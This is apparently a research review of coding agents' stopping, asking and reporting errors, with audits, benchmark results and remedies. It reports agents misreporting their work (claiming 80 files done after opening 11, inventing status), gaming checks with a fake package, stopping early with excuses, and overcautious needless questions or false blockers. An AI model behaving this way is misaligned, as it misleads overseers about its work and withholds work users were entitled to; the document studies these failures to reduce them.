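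This is good evidence that a model's answer about what it needs poorly predicts what it will do. It is weaker evidence about handing work back, because the tasks weren't programming projects and the models couldn't ask a person for help. Using an unnecessary tool can also be a sensible way to check an answer.

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. The first two experiments also switched off the models' reasoning so that they couldn't solve the task before estimating their chances. Today's agents may estimate their abilities more accurately. Nobody has yet measured both a current coding agent's confidence and how readily it continues on the same long job.

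### Avoiding a full context window

An agent that fills its context window may lose information through compaction, or fail if its harness has no compaction. If that happened often in training, the model could have learned to finish before it ran out of space. If this explanation is right, the agent should hurry as it approaches its own estimate of the limit, even when that estimate is wrong.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model kept track of its own context window when engineers used it in Devin, the company's coding agent. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even if it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. The engineers called this pattern "context anxiety", although the term describes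 behaviour, not a feeling that anyone has detected.

Instructions to keep going didn't work well enough until the engineers repeated them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The engineers then found a better solution, which was to use a version of the model with a million-token context window but limit it to 200,000 tokens. The model then had far more room than it appeared to need, and it stopped rushing.

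Cognition's comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of why an agent stops early among the evidence for the five explanations. Cognition changed the apparent limit but kept the amount of text the agent could use at 200,000 tokens, and the agent's behaviour changed. But it published no success rates or number of runs for the comparison, and the million-token version could have differed in other ways.

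Anthropic saw the same problem when it built a harness for Sonnet 4.5. Compaction wasn't enough, because the agent continued in the same session with a shortened history. Starting a fresh agent with an empty context window and a written handover worked. Anthropic's 2025 documentation also warns that Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work as it approaches the context limit".

Accounts of the next model, Opus 4.5, conflict. Anthropic found that the behaviour had disappeared, so its engineers no longer needed fresh starts. Greenblatt often saw the model finish just before it ran out of context. The difference may come from the tasks. Anthropic's engineers had it build apps from a written specification, with a second agent checking the result, while Greenblatt gave it large, loosely defined projects.

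This explanation fits Opus 4.6 less well. Greenblatt saw it stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a million-token window. It may have learned to stop early on shorter windows, or it may have been responding to the amount of work already done. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Anthropic advises developers not to show the newer Fable 5 how many tokens remain, and notes that late in a long session the model occasionally ends a turn by promising work instead of doing it.

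A full context window can't explain every early stop. The research agent that gave up after 65 seconds had barely used its context. *Multi-step SWE* didn't report how full the window was when each agent stopped, so its results can't show how many stops came near the limit.

### Overestimating the remaining work

An agent that expects the rest of a job to take two weeks might stop even if it could finish in twenty minutes. None of the time-estimation studies tested whether agents stop because of their estimates, and the studies found only modest overestimates in the newest agents.

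Greenblatt's observations offer some support. Agents used imaginary time constraints, and any budget they had, as excuses to leave work undone. Greenblatt found it better to set the budget higher than necessary and to avoid any hint that the agent should hurry. But an agent that cites a time constraint may not have estimated how long the work will take. When Greenblatt questioned one about its excuse, it replied that it had been looking for a reason to exit. That answer isn't reliable evidence of what caused the stop either, since the model may be producing a plausible account of its transcript.

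The final reports in *Multi-step SWE* are a more serious problem for this explanation. The agents had a timer, so they could compare the remaining work with the remaining time, but they gave the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3% of failed steps. An unstated time estimate could still have mattered in the 26% of failed steps where the agent listed a gap and stopped. It doesn't explain the 52% where the agent reported that everything was done, because an agent that believes it has finished has no remaining work to overestimate.

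## Measuring the errors in real sessions and in tests

Benchmarks can show that an agent stops too soon on a chosen set of tasks, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. Session records, which are the harness's logs of user messages, agent replies and tool calls, are a better source for that. They cover a great deal of real work but seldom show whether a particular question or stop was necessary.

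### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on the largest set of records, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The researchers couldn't read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude judge how complex each goal was and why the work had stopped.

The researchers counted by turn. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of the data come from work much shorter than the billing migration.

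In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex goals, but the increase was smaller. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted in 7.1%.

More experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. But they were also more likely to let it act without approving each step (over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users). Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong.

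The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or explain something technical | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | The agent was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
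| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These categories record what the agent asked for, but not whether it needed to ask. The 21% for diagnostic details could include needless requests, such as asking the user to run tests the agent could run itself, as well as necessary ones, such as asking what an app looks like on the user's phone. The requests for credentials and approval could be just as mixed. Identifying the needless ones would require knowing which files, tools and permissions the agent had when it asked.

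Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It suggests that the increase in questions on more complex goals shows some awareness of uncertainty. That may be right, but complex goals also tend to take more steps, and an agent with a fixed chance of asking a pointless question at each step would show the same increase. The study also doesn't count the questions that Claude Code should have asked but didn't.

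### What users object to

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt, especially as about 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code. The two studies may count questions differently, and developers who volunteer their logs are probably not typical users. Still, a user who has to correct nearly half of an agent's turns might prefer that it ask more questions.

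Researchers can also use objections to find errors. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. The first pass produced 29,896 episodes. A second pass checked whether the conversation supported each one and kept 53.9%. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. The sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent.

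In 11.6% of the remaining episodes, the agent misread the project or the state of the system. Some of these misreadings would be stale beliefs, but the category also includes misunderstandings of the code. The agent misreported its own work in 22.6% and broke an explicit instruction in 38.3%. An episode could have more than one label.

Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Another declined to take a screenshot although its browser tool could take one, which is a false blocker. Tang and colleagues grouped such cases with many other broken instructions, so their percentages don't show how common either error is.

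The method also finds only errors that a developer objected to in the chat. If the developer answers a needless question without complaint, or never notices that the agent relied on an outdated note, the method doesn't count the error.

### The Laurenzo audit

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, posted an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions on GitHub. Laurenzo wrote that Claude had got so much worse that "it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

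The full text is also in benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The 6,852 session files came from benvanik's own work on four projects between 30 January and 1 April, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis.

Part of the audit relies on a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a set moment. When the agent tried to end its turn, benvanik's hook searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases. If it found any of them, it blocked the agent from stopping and sent a correction such as "Do not ask. Keep going."

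| What the phrase was taken to show | Example | Count, 8–25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a failure | "not caused by my changes" | 73 |
| Asking permission to continue | "should I continue?" | 40 |
| Stopping too soon | "good stopping point" | 18 |
| Dismissing a fault as a known limitation | "future work" | 14 |
| Using the session's length as an excuse | "continue in a new session" | 4 |

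The audit gives a total of 173 after 8 March and none before, but its categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176.

Between the first two weeks of the data and the middle of March, the number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. User interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

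The audit's explanation is a cut in the model's reasoning, which Claude Code had begun to hide in early March. In a Hacker News thread about the audit, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He also said that Opus 4.6 had by default set its own reasoning length since 9 February, and that the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

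Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
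- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed this four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Only the first change could have affected the hook's counts, which end on 25 March. Even that effect is doubtful, because the audit's author wrote on Hacker News that the sessions ran at maximum effort, with the setting that lets the model choose its own reasoning length turned off. The agent had also started reading fewer files in mid-February, before any of the three changes. The instruction to be concise came two weeks after the audit's data ended, so it can't explain the "laziness" in the audit, although Nolan lists it among the causes.

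Cherny, who posts as bcherny, later read five transcripts from another user whose sessions all ran at high effort. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts. This supports the audit's general claim that too little reasoning leads to bad work, but it doesn't explain why benvanik's agent kept stopping.

The amount of work also grew, from 1,498 Claude Code requests to the model in February to 119,341 in March, as benvanik began running many more agents at once. At March's average rate per request, the hook would have fired about twice in February, so February's count of zero is weak evidence of a change. Better evidence is that the hook didn't fire on 7 March, the busiest day, when the same rate would have produced about 17 alerts. But benvanik doesn't say when they installed the hook, so it may not have been running yet.

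The measures of reading and interruptions are rates, so a larger workload alone can't explain them, but the work could also have become harder. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that dozens of agents adding over 100,000 lines in a weekend had left code that no model could easily maintain.

### What phrase counts get wrong

The hook checks the wording of a message, not whether the message is true. If a colleague on the billing project broke the invoice tests yesterday and the agent correctly reports a "pre-existing" failure, the hook would count the report as a violation and send the agent a message saying that its own work had caused the failure. The hook would also flag "I fixed the existing bug" and a harmless remark that the customer's basket stays saved until the "next session".

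The list also misses errors. "Let's leave the rest for tomorrow" contains none of the listed phrases, and an agent that wrongly reports success may not use any of them. Since benvanik added each phrase after a particular incident, the list reflects the complaints of that period. A later model could stop just as often but use different wording, and the count would fall.

How the script counts also affects the totals. It classifies each message by the first phrase on its list that matches. Phrases about responsibility come first, so a message that both denies responsibility and asks for permission counts only as denying responsibility. The script also fires at most once per turn, so it doesn't count a second attempt to stop.

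A fairer comparison would be to run the same list over the older logs and have people read a sample of messages, both with and without listed phrases, not knowing their dates. The readers could then estimate how many alerts were mistaken and how many bad stops the list missed. This check matters because Tang and colleagues' second pass removed nearly half of what a capable model had flagged, and a list of phrases is much cruder than a model. Without the check, a phrase count works best as an alarm. If the count jumps for the same user doing the same kind of work, someone should read the sessions.

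A log of the agent's actions can be better evidence than what the agent says. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. The agent reported that it had done them all, but it had opened only 11. A script could find this kind of error by comparing the agent's report with the log of files it opened.

### Why a good score can still mean many needless questions

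When people have labelled which tasks need help, a test can score an agent's requests for help by precision, recall and F1, as HiL-Bench does. Precision is the share of the agent's requests that were needed, recall is the share of needed requests that the agent made, and F1 combines the two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when it needs help | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Asks when it doesn't | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
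| Precision | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 60 ÷ 65 = 92% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are almost equal, although A asks far more often. Suppose that only 5% of real tasks need help, and that both agents behave as they did in the test. Of 2,000 real tasks, 100 would need help. Agent A would ask in 90 of those and make needless requests in 60% of the other 1,900, or 1,140 tasks, so only 7% of its requests would be warranted. Agent B would make 60 warranted requests and 95 needless ones, so 39% of its requests would be warranted.

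Recall stays the same, but precision falls because so few tasks now need help. False blockers likewise outnumbered cases of over-persistence in ordinary work. When the share of tasks that need help (the *base rate*) is low, an agent that scores reasonably well on a test can still annoy users with needless requests in real work.

A may still be the better agent. In the 2,000 real tasks, it makes 1,045 more needless requests than B but misses 30 fewer cases where it needed help, so it is the better choice if one missed case does more harm than about 35 needless requests. That could be true for a team whose agent can delete customer records. In the original test, A makes only 55 more needless requests and again misses 30 fewer cases, so the threshold is about two.

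The 5% is made up, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. Finding it would require people to label a random sample of tasks, including those in which the agent asked nothing. The SWE-chat records could help because they link sessions to saved versions of the code. Labelers could use these to check whether the answer to an agent's question was already in the project, but not whether a server was down at the time.

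Researchers can also compare how many questions two agents need to reach the same result, without labelling each question. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) reports that a small model trained to ask questions matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks with missing information while asking 41% fewer questions. Every task lacked information, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model would ask when nothing was missing.

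### A continuation test

A more direct way to find needless stops is to see what happens if nobody helps. Whenever the agent asks for something or declares itself blocked, the harness replies that nobody is available and that the agent should continue as far as its permissions allow. The researchers then count how often it succeeds:

continuation rate = successes within permissions ÷ all stops to ask or report a blocker

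Suppose an agent stops in 100 runs. After the reply, it completes the task within its permissions in 55, completes it by breaking a rule in 10, and fails in 35. The continuation rate is 55%. The 10 rule-breaking runs can't count as successes, because if an agent asks for a test key and then uses the company's live key, its question may have been necessary. Researchers would therefore have to check the agent's commands as well as its final code.

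An agent that continues without an answer could also succeed by luck. If it asked which of three date formats to use, a guess will be right about a third of the time. The harness could save the state of the project each time the agent stops to ask, then have it continue from that state several times without an answer. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten continuations probably didn't need the answer, but one that succeeds in only three may have guessed.

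No published study seems to have run this test on coding agents. The closest precedent is *Grading the Grader* (2026), which tested a data-analysis agent and prompted it again when it ended without a usable final answer. The agent recovered in 94 of 98 tasks, but in most of these it had already worked out the answer and only failed to present it as a single number. The hook in the Laurenzo audit also made an agent continue, but benvanik didn't count how often the extra work succeeded.

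Repeatedly pressing an agent to finish may also lead it to do something it shouldn't. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes an experiment to measure this risk, in which the harness urges the agent up to six times to continue, even though stopping and reporting is always the safe choice.

The test works badly for questions about preferences. If the billing agent asks whether invoices should list tax separately and nobody answers, it will pick a layout, and the code may pass its tests with either one. The stop then counts as needless, although the user may have cared a great deal about the layout. The researchers would have to remove such questions from the count or have the person who set the task judge the result.

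The test also doesn't measure the extra time and tokens an agent uses when it continues without an answer. The researchers should record these, because an agent might spend three hours working out something the user could have told it in a minute. A failed continuation doesn't prove that the question was warranted, because the agent might have failed even with an answer. Running some continuations with a real answer would help to check this. If the agent still fails, the missing information wasn't its main problem.

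This test can't measure anything about an agent that never asks for help. It needs to be paired with a test in which necessary information is missing, because otherwise a reckless agent could look better than a careful one.

### Matching errors to tests

| Error | Observable sign | Suitable test | Likely false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | The agent acts on a note that current files or settings contradict | Change one fact between sessions and record the next action | The note is current and the code is out of date |
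| Outdated plan | The agent continues an old list after reading a new requirement | Change a requirement after the agent has planned | The change doesn't affect the remaining items |
| Wrong time estimate | The estimate ratio is far from 1 | Ask about a defined piece of work, then time it | The estimate includes a wait for other people |
| Needless request | The answer was in a file the agent could open | Continuation test | A preference that the tests don't check |
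| Missed question | The user corrects a choice the agent never mentioned | Remove a necessary fact, as in HiL-Bench | Any sensible choice would have done |
| False blocker | The reported failure disappears when someone repeats the command | Pair a temporary fault with a lasting one that looks the same | A real fault that someone has since repaired |
| Early stop | The agent ends with requested work missing and time left | Check every requirement with hidden tests | The user had agreed to leave that part out |
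| Over-persistence | The agent keeps trying after the cause is clear | Add a lasting fault, as in ImpasseBench, and count later calls | Well-spaced retries while a server restarts |

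## Instructions, tools and training that reduce the errors

People can try to reduce these errors by changing the instructions a model reads, the harness that runs it, its training, or when someone reviews its work. New instructions take minutes to write, but few have published test results. Harness changes take more effort but are better supported by evidence.

### Acting before asking

In April 2026, Anthropic added two rules to the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.7, the standing text that comes before a user's messages in its chat apps. The software developer Willison (2026) identified them by comparing the two prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

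One rule targets needless requests for help. If a request leaves out minor details, the model should make a reasonable attempt straight away, and ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information. If a tool could supply that information, the model should use it. The other rule targets false reports of being blocked. The app doesn't load every tool at the start of a conversation, so the model must search for a suitable one before telling the user it can't access something, such as a calendar. A coding agent that followed both rules would run the invoice tests itself, and would check the settings before reporting that the test key was missing.

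Anthropic has published no measurements of either rule and has since changed both. The prompt dated 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has a stronger rule about searching for tools, which the model should "treat as free". It drops the section on acting before asking but keeps a line encouraging the model to attempt an ambiguous query before asking about it. The June prompt for Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has that line but neither of the April sections.

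These changes don't show that the rules failed. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, and that the published prompts leave out blocks of text for particular tools. A rule could have moved into one of the omitted blocks. The April wording may also have suited one model in particular, since Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* says that Opus 4.7 uses tools less often than 4.6 unless the user asks.

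Some users give their agents the opposite rule, to ask whenever they can't find something, because undoing a wrong guess takes longer than answering a question.

### Finishing before stopping

On long unattended jobs, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step, or by asking permission for a step the request already covered. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes two blocks of text that developers can use to prevent this.

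Like the reminder for Fable 5, the first block tells the model that the user isn't watching and that it can take reversible actions without asking. According to Anthropic, much of the effect comes from the sentence about the user. The model should stop only for destructive actions, real changes of scope or input that only the user can provide, and not because the session is long. Before ending its turn, it should reread its last paragraph and, if it finds a plan, a question or a promise there, do that work first.

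The second block covers questions that come up partway through a task. The agent first does everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It then either states an assumption and continues, or delivers the finished work with the question at the end of the message. If the billing agent had no test key, it would finish the invoice changes before asking for one, so less work would be delayed while it waited for the user's reply.

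Anthropic gives no success rates for these blocks and warns that the first can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Results may also differ between models. In the HiL-Dynamics tests, a forceful instruction to ask questions affected Codex far more than Claude Code.

To prevent false reports of success, another instruction requires the agent to base every claim about its progress on the result of a tool call. According to a summary of its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic says this nearly eliminated invented status reports. But the instruction doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The agent whose layout engine passed every public test had good evidence for its report but was wrong about the hidden cases.

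Instructions can also help with outdated knowledge from training. At low reasoning effort, Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to answer from memory instead of searching. Anthropic suggests raising the effort, or telling the model to search for names in fast-moving fields even if it recognises them. This would help if the payment provider had changed its key format, but it would also lead to some unnecessary searches.

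Any of these rules can stop being useful. In notes on remarks by Anthropic staff, Willison reports that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the newest models' work, and that Anthropic recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. A team that adds a rule after every bad session should also test removing old ones.

### Estimates without weeks

Some developers tell agents to estimate in files changed or tool calls instead of days, to avoid the unit in which people have recorded their own work. Others give the agent a conversion rate, such as ten minutes of its time for every week a person would need. No published test seems to have measured how well either method works.

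In the billing example, the exchange rate would have turned the agent's estimate of two weeks into 20 minutes, a ninefold underestimate if the second phase takes three hours like the first. A rate that fit this phase would be wrong for others, because how long a task takes a human is a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. The right rate also changes with each new model.

Estimating in files or tool calls avoids converting work into time, but a user who needs to know whether the work will be ready by Friday still has to do that conversion. The new unit could also be biased, since models that overestimate minutes tend to underestimate tokens. Banning estimates in weeks could remove the ten-day finance review from the plan, even though that part of the estimate was right. A plan can keep the review by listing the agent's work and the waiting time separately.

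### Showing the agent how long things take

A harness can measure time so that the model doesn't have to estimate it. On every turn, it could show how long the session has run, how long the last command took and how much time has passed since the user's last message. The project's instructions could add facts that the agent can't work out in advance, such as the staging server's two-minute restart time. An agent with both would have a reason to try the server again before reporting that it is down.

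Anthropic's developer API has a message type that would suit clock readings. The harness adds a reminder after the latest tool results, and the model no longer sees it once a later message arrives. Anthropic recommends the feature for other reminders, but it would also keep outdated clock readings from piling up in the model's context.

Access to a clock lets agents judge past durations well but doesn't make them good at forecasting. Showing them elapsed time is therefore more likely to improve their decisions about waiting and retrying than the estimates in their plans. It could also make them hurry, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it believed its context window was nearly full. Showing only the time spent, with no countdown, might reduce that risk, but nobody has tested this.

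A log of past durations is a more direct remedy for bad forecasts. The harness would record how long each task took and show the agent the most recent entries before it estimates a new one. The billing agent would see that the first phase took three hours. The log would reflect changes in speed that a fixed exchange rate misses. After a change of model, though, the first estimates would rely on the old model's times. The log would also help less with work unlike anything in it. This method also lacks a published test on coding agents.

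### Progress files that the agent checks

Harness changes such as the escalation tool, PlanFence and rules that retire old memories have reduced particular errors in experiments. Progress files have less experimental support, but they are easy to set up and address several of the errors.

In Anthropic's design for long-running agents, the agent works on one item from the project's feature list in each coding session. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the company's guidance, describes the failures that led to this design. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway. Agents in later sessions saw how much had already been built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

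JR Academy recommends a feature list that the agent can't change, and a quick test at the start of every session so that the agent doesn't build on a broken system. According to AI Engineer, Anthropic's team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a file in that format.

But an agent that trusts an outdated progress file will repeat its errors. On day three of the billing project, a start-of-session routine could go like this:

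1. *Read the notes and the recent Git history.* The notes list the test key as missing and the payment tests as the next job.
2. *Check the facts that the next job depends on.* The project's settings now contain a test key, so the agent corrects the note and dates it.
3. *Compare the requirements with the version recorded beside the to-do list.* Nothing has changed, so the list still applies.
4. *Run a quick test.* The invoice tests pass, but staging refuses a call. The agent waits for the two minutes that a restart takes and tries again, and the call succeeds.
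5. *Read the log of durations.* The first phase took three hours, so the agent estimates three hours for the second and lists the finance review separately.
6. *Write down what will count as finished.* The payment tests must pass on staging, and the invoice tests must still pass.

The routine would take a few minutes. No study has tested it as a whole, but the StateWise experiments suggest that the second step should be specific. An agent told only to check the project's current state often failed to correct the belief that mattered. The step should also stay within the project's own settings, because an agent that searched every folder for a key might find the live one. The routine runs only once per session, so the agent could still miss a key that arrived an hour later.

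### Summaries that keep the reasons

After a mid-session compaction, the agent depends on the summary. Anthropic gives developers an instruction for writing one. The summary should preserve problems and their solutions, options the agent rejected and why, the user's decisions and limits, the current state of the work, unfinished tasks, and exact details such as names and numbers. It should stay close to the user's words and condense the model's explanations much further.

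This instruction addresses Helwig's complaint that compaction keeps the plan but loses the reasons for it. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that Fable 5.1 responds well to it. A summary could still present an old test result as current, because the instruction doesn't require the agent to include when it last checked each fact. A team could fix this by adding that requirement.

Compacting less often also helps, and it may cost less than developers expect. Rereading text that Fable 5.1 has already processed costs $0.25 per million tokens, 2.5% of the normal input price, so Anthropic suggests trying later compaction points.

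A harness can also keep the full history outside the context window, as Anthropic's Managed Agents service does with a permanent log of the session. According to Anthropic, the agent can reread the events just before a particular moment, or the relevant history before it acts. It could use the log to recover the reason for an old decision, if it recognises the need to look.

The same service can turn a lasting blocker into a temporary one. If the container that runs the agent's commands fails, the harness reports the failure to the model and can start a new container if the model tries again. In ImpasseBench, by contrast, some agents lost their sandbox permanently and kept calling it.

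### A separate check on completion

Agents often report success too soon, so some harnesses use another model to decide whether the work is finished. Claude Code does this with its /goal command. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user writes a condition, and a small, fast model checks it after every turn. If the condition doesn't hold, Claude Code starts another turn instead of handing control back. The goal ends when the condition holds, when the checking model judges it impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix.

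Anthropic's harness for building apps also separates the work from the judgement, with one agent to plan, another to write the code and a third to evaluate the result. An outside check makes sense because agents tend to praise their own work, but it is unreliable if the condition it checks is poorly chosen. An agent could satisfy "all tests pass" by writing a fake package, as agents did in Matter's experiment. A condition such as "customers are using the new provider" depends on the finance department, so the agent could not meet it alone and would keep working when it should stop if the checking model failed to recognise this. A better condition for the billing project would cover only the agent's own work and forbid changes to the tests.

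### Harnesses selected for stopping

Developers could also search automatically for a harness that makes an agent stop at the right time. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, without changing the model's weights. They used command-line tasks and tasks in a simulated online shop. Some tasks were possible and others were blocked, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed.

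To handle a blocked task correctly, the agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and stop with the right reason. In an early test on command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84.4% of cases but met all three requirements in only 40.6%. It often noticed the obstacle but then invented a result or failed to stop with the right reason.

In each of the search's eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three changes to the prompts, control flow or stopping rules, and the program kept the best version so far. On the command-line tasks used for the search, rewarding only correct stops on blocked tasks raised them from 45.3% to 93.8%, while a separate search that also rewarded completing possible tasks raised correct stops from 53.1% to 76.6%.

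These gains did not carry over to new shop tasks. The table shows the results for 32 blocked tasks and 32 possible ones.

| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Possible tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Selected on blocked tasks only | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Selected on both kinds | 31.3% | 59.4% |

Selecting only for correct stops halved the agent's success on possible tasks and did not help on new blocked ones. The exact gap is uncertain because each result comes from one attempt per task and the two searches differed in more than their rewards. On new, possible command-line tasks, the harness selected on blocked tasks solved 55.6%, while the other harness solved 63.7%. It wrongly gave up on 4.4%, compared with 0.7% for the other, which can explain only about half of the difference in success.

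Eleven obstacles in the new shop tasks appeared only after the agent had started work. The agent did not stop properly on any of them with any harness, even by a looser standard. Coding agents often meet obstacles this way, when a command fails halfway through a job.

Chen and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy. They asked the agent once, in neutral words, to reconsider. On the shop tasks, this corrected 57.9% of wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and reversed only 2.5% of correct ones. On command-line tasks, it produced no fully correct stops in runs where the agent hadn't already stopped. It also led the agent to give up on a few tasks that were possible (2.3% at the command line and 3.5% in the shop).

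### Training a model to judge its own ability

Training could reduce both over-persistence and needless requests for help if it taught a model which tasks it can do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to decide, before attempting a maths or science question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model.

To find the right decision for each question, the researchers had the model attempt it five times. They counted a maths question as solvable if at least one answer was correct. For science questions, which were multiple choice, they required three correct answers to allow for lucky guesses.

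The researchers then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy either the right decision alone or an explanation followed by the right decision. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, gaining a point if the decision was right and losing a point if it was wrong.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The judgement score is the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions, where 1 is perfect. Ability retained compares the model's performance on the questions themselves before and after training.

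| Training | Maths judgement | Maths ability retained | Science judgement | Science ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Copying the decision alone | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.31 | 20.7% |
| Copying it with the model's own explanation | 0.65 | 95.0% | 0.60 | 86.9% |
| Copying it with a stronger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96.4% | 0.64 | 87.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.64 | 101.9% |

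When Qwen3-4B learned to copy bare decisions, it lost most of its ability to solve the problems. Its judgement also got worse, because those decisions reflected what it could do before the training. The researchers therefore retested every trained model's ability before grading its judgement.

Reinforcement learning gave the best balance overall, but it didn't score highest in every comparison. On science questions, the largest model scored 0.57 after reinforcement learning and 0.61 after being trained to copy decisions with its own explanations. Mixing ordinary maths problems into supervised training also prevented the loss of ability in Qwen3-4B. In that comparison, supervised training reached a judgement score of 0.75 and reinforcement learning 0.85, so the loss of ability wasn't the only reason for the gap.

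A model can also hand over the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. After training with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B decided to solve 82.4% of the maths questions itself, very close to the 81.8% it could solve. But 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 87.8% after reinforcement learning. A coding agent could similarly ask a sensible number of questions at the wrong moments.

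The study's conditions differ greatly from those coding agents work in. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and made one decision at the start of a short question. They had no tools to check and no permissions to respect. The reward also treated an unnecessary handover and a hopeless attempt as equally bad, which they rarely would be in a three-day migration. Elfeki and colleagues' training experiment on HiL-Bench is closer to coding agents' work, although every task in it had missing information.

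### Check-ins that follow the developer

Developers can also accept that an agent will make mistakes and decide when a person should check its work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 developers, nearly all of whom had at least eight years of programming experience and used coding agents every week. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and nine about outdated or incorrect context.

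The survey is small, but it suggests that experienced users don't simply want fewer questions. A milestone check-in could also limit the damage from a stale plan or a wrong guess, because the user could correct it before the agent built more on it.

Hedwig is a coding agent that adapts how often it checks in to suit the developer. It records which actions the developer approves, rejects or corrects. A small statistical model then scores each new action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its security risk and the outcome of similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig acts without comment, acts and tells the developer, or asks first. It asks less often in a part of the project after several approvals there, and more often after several rejections. The developer can withdraw trust at any time. Strict rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, are built into the surrounding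 program so that the model can't reinterpret them.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned from the developers' decisions, and Claude Code got the same preferences as written rules. Another model judged that the cautious developer needed four check-ins and the permissive one needed none.

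| Agent and developer | Needed check-ins made | Needed check-ins missed | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 0 | 0 | 4 |
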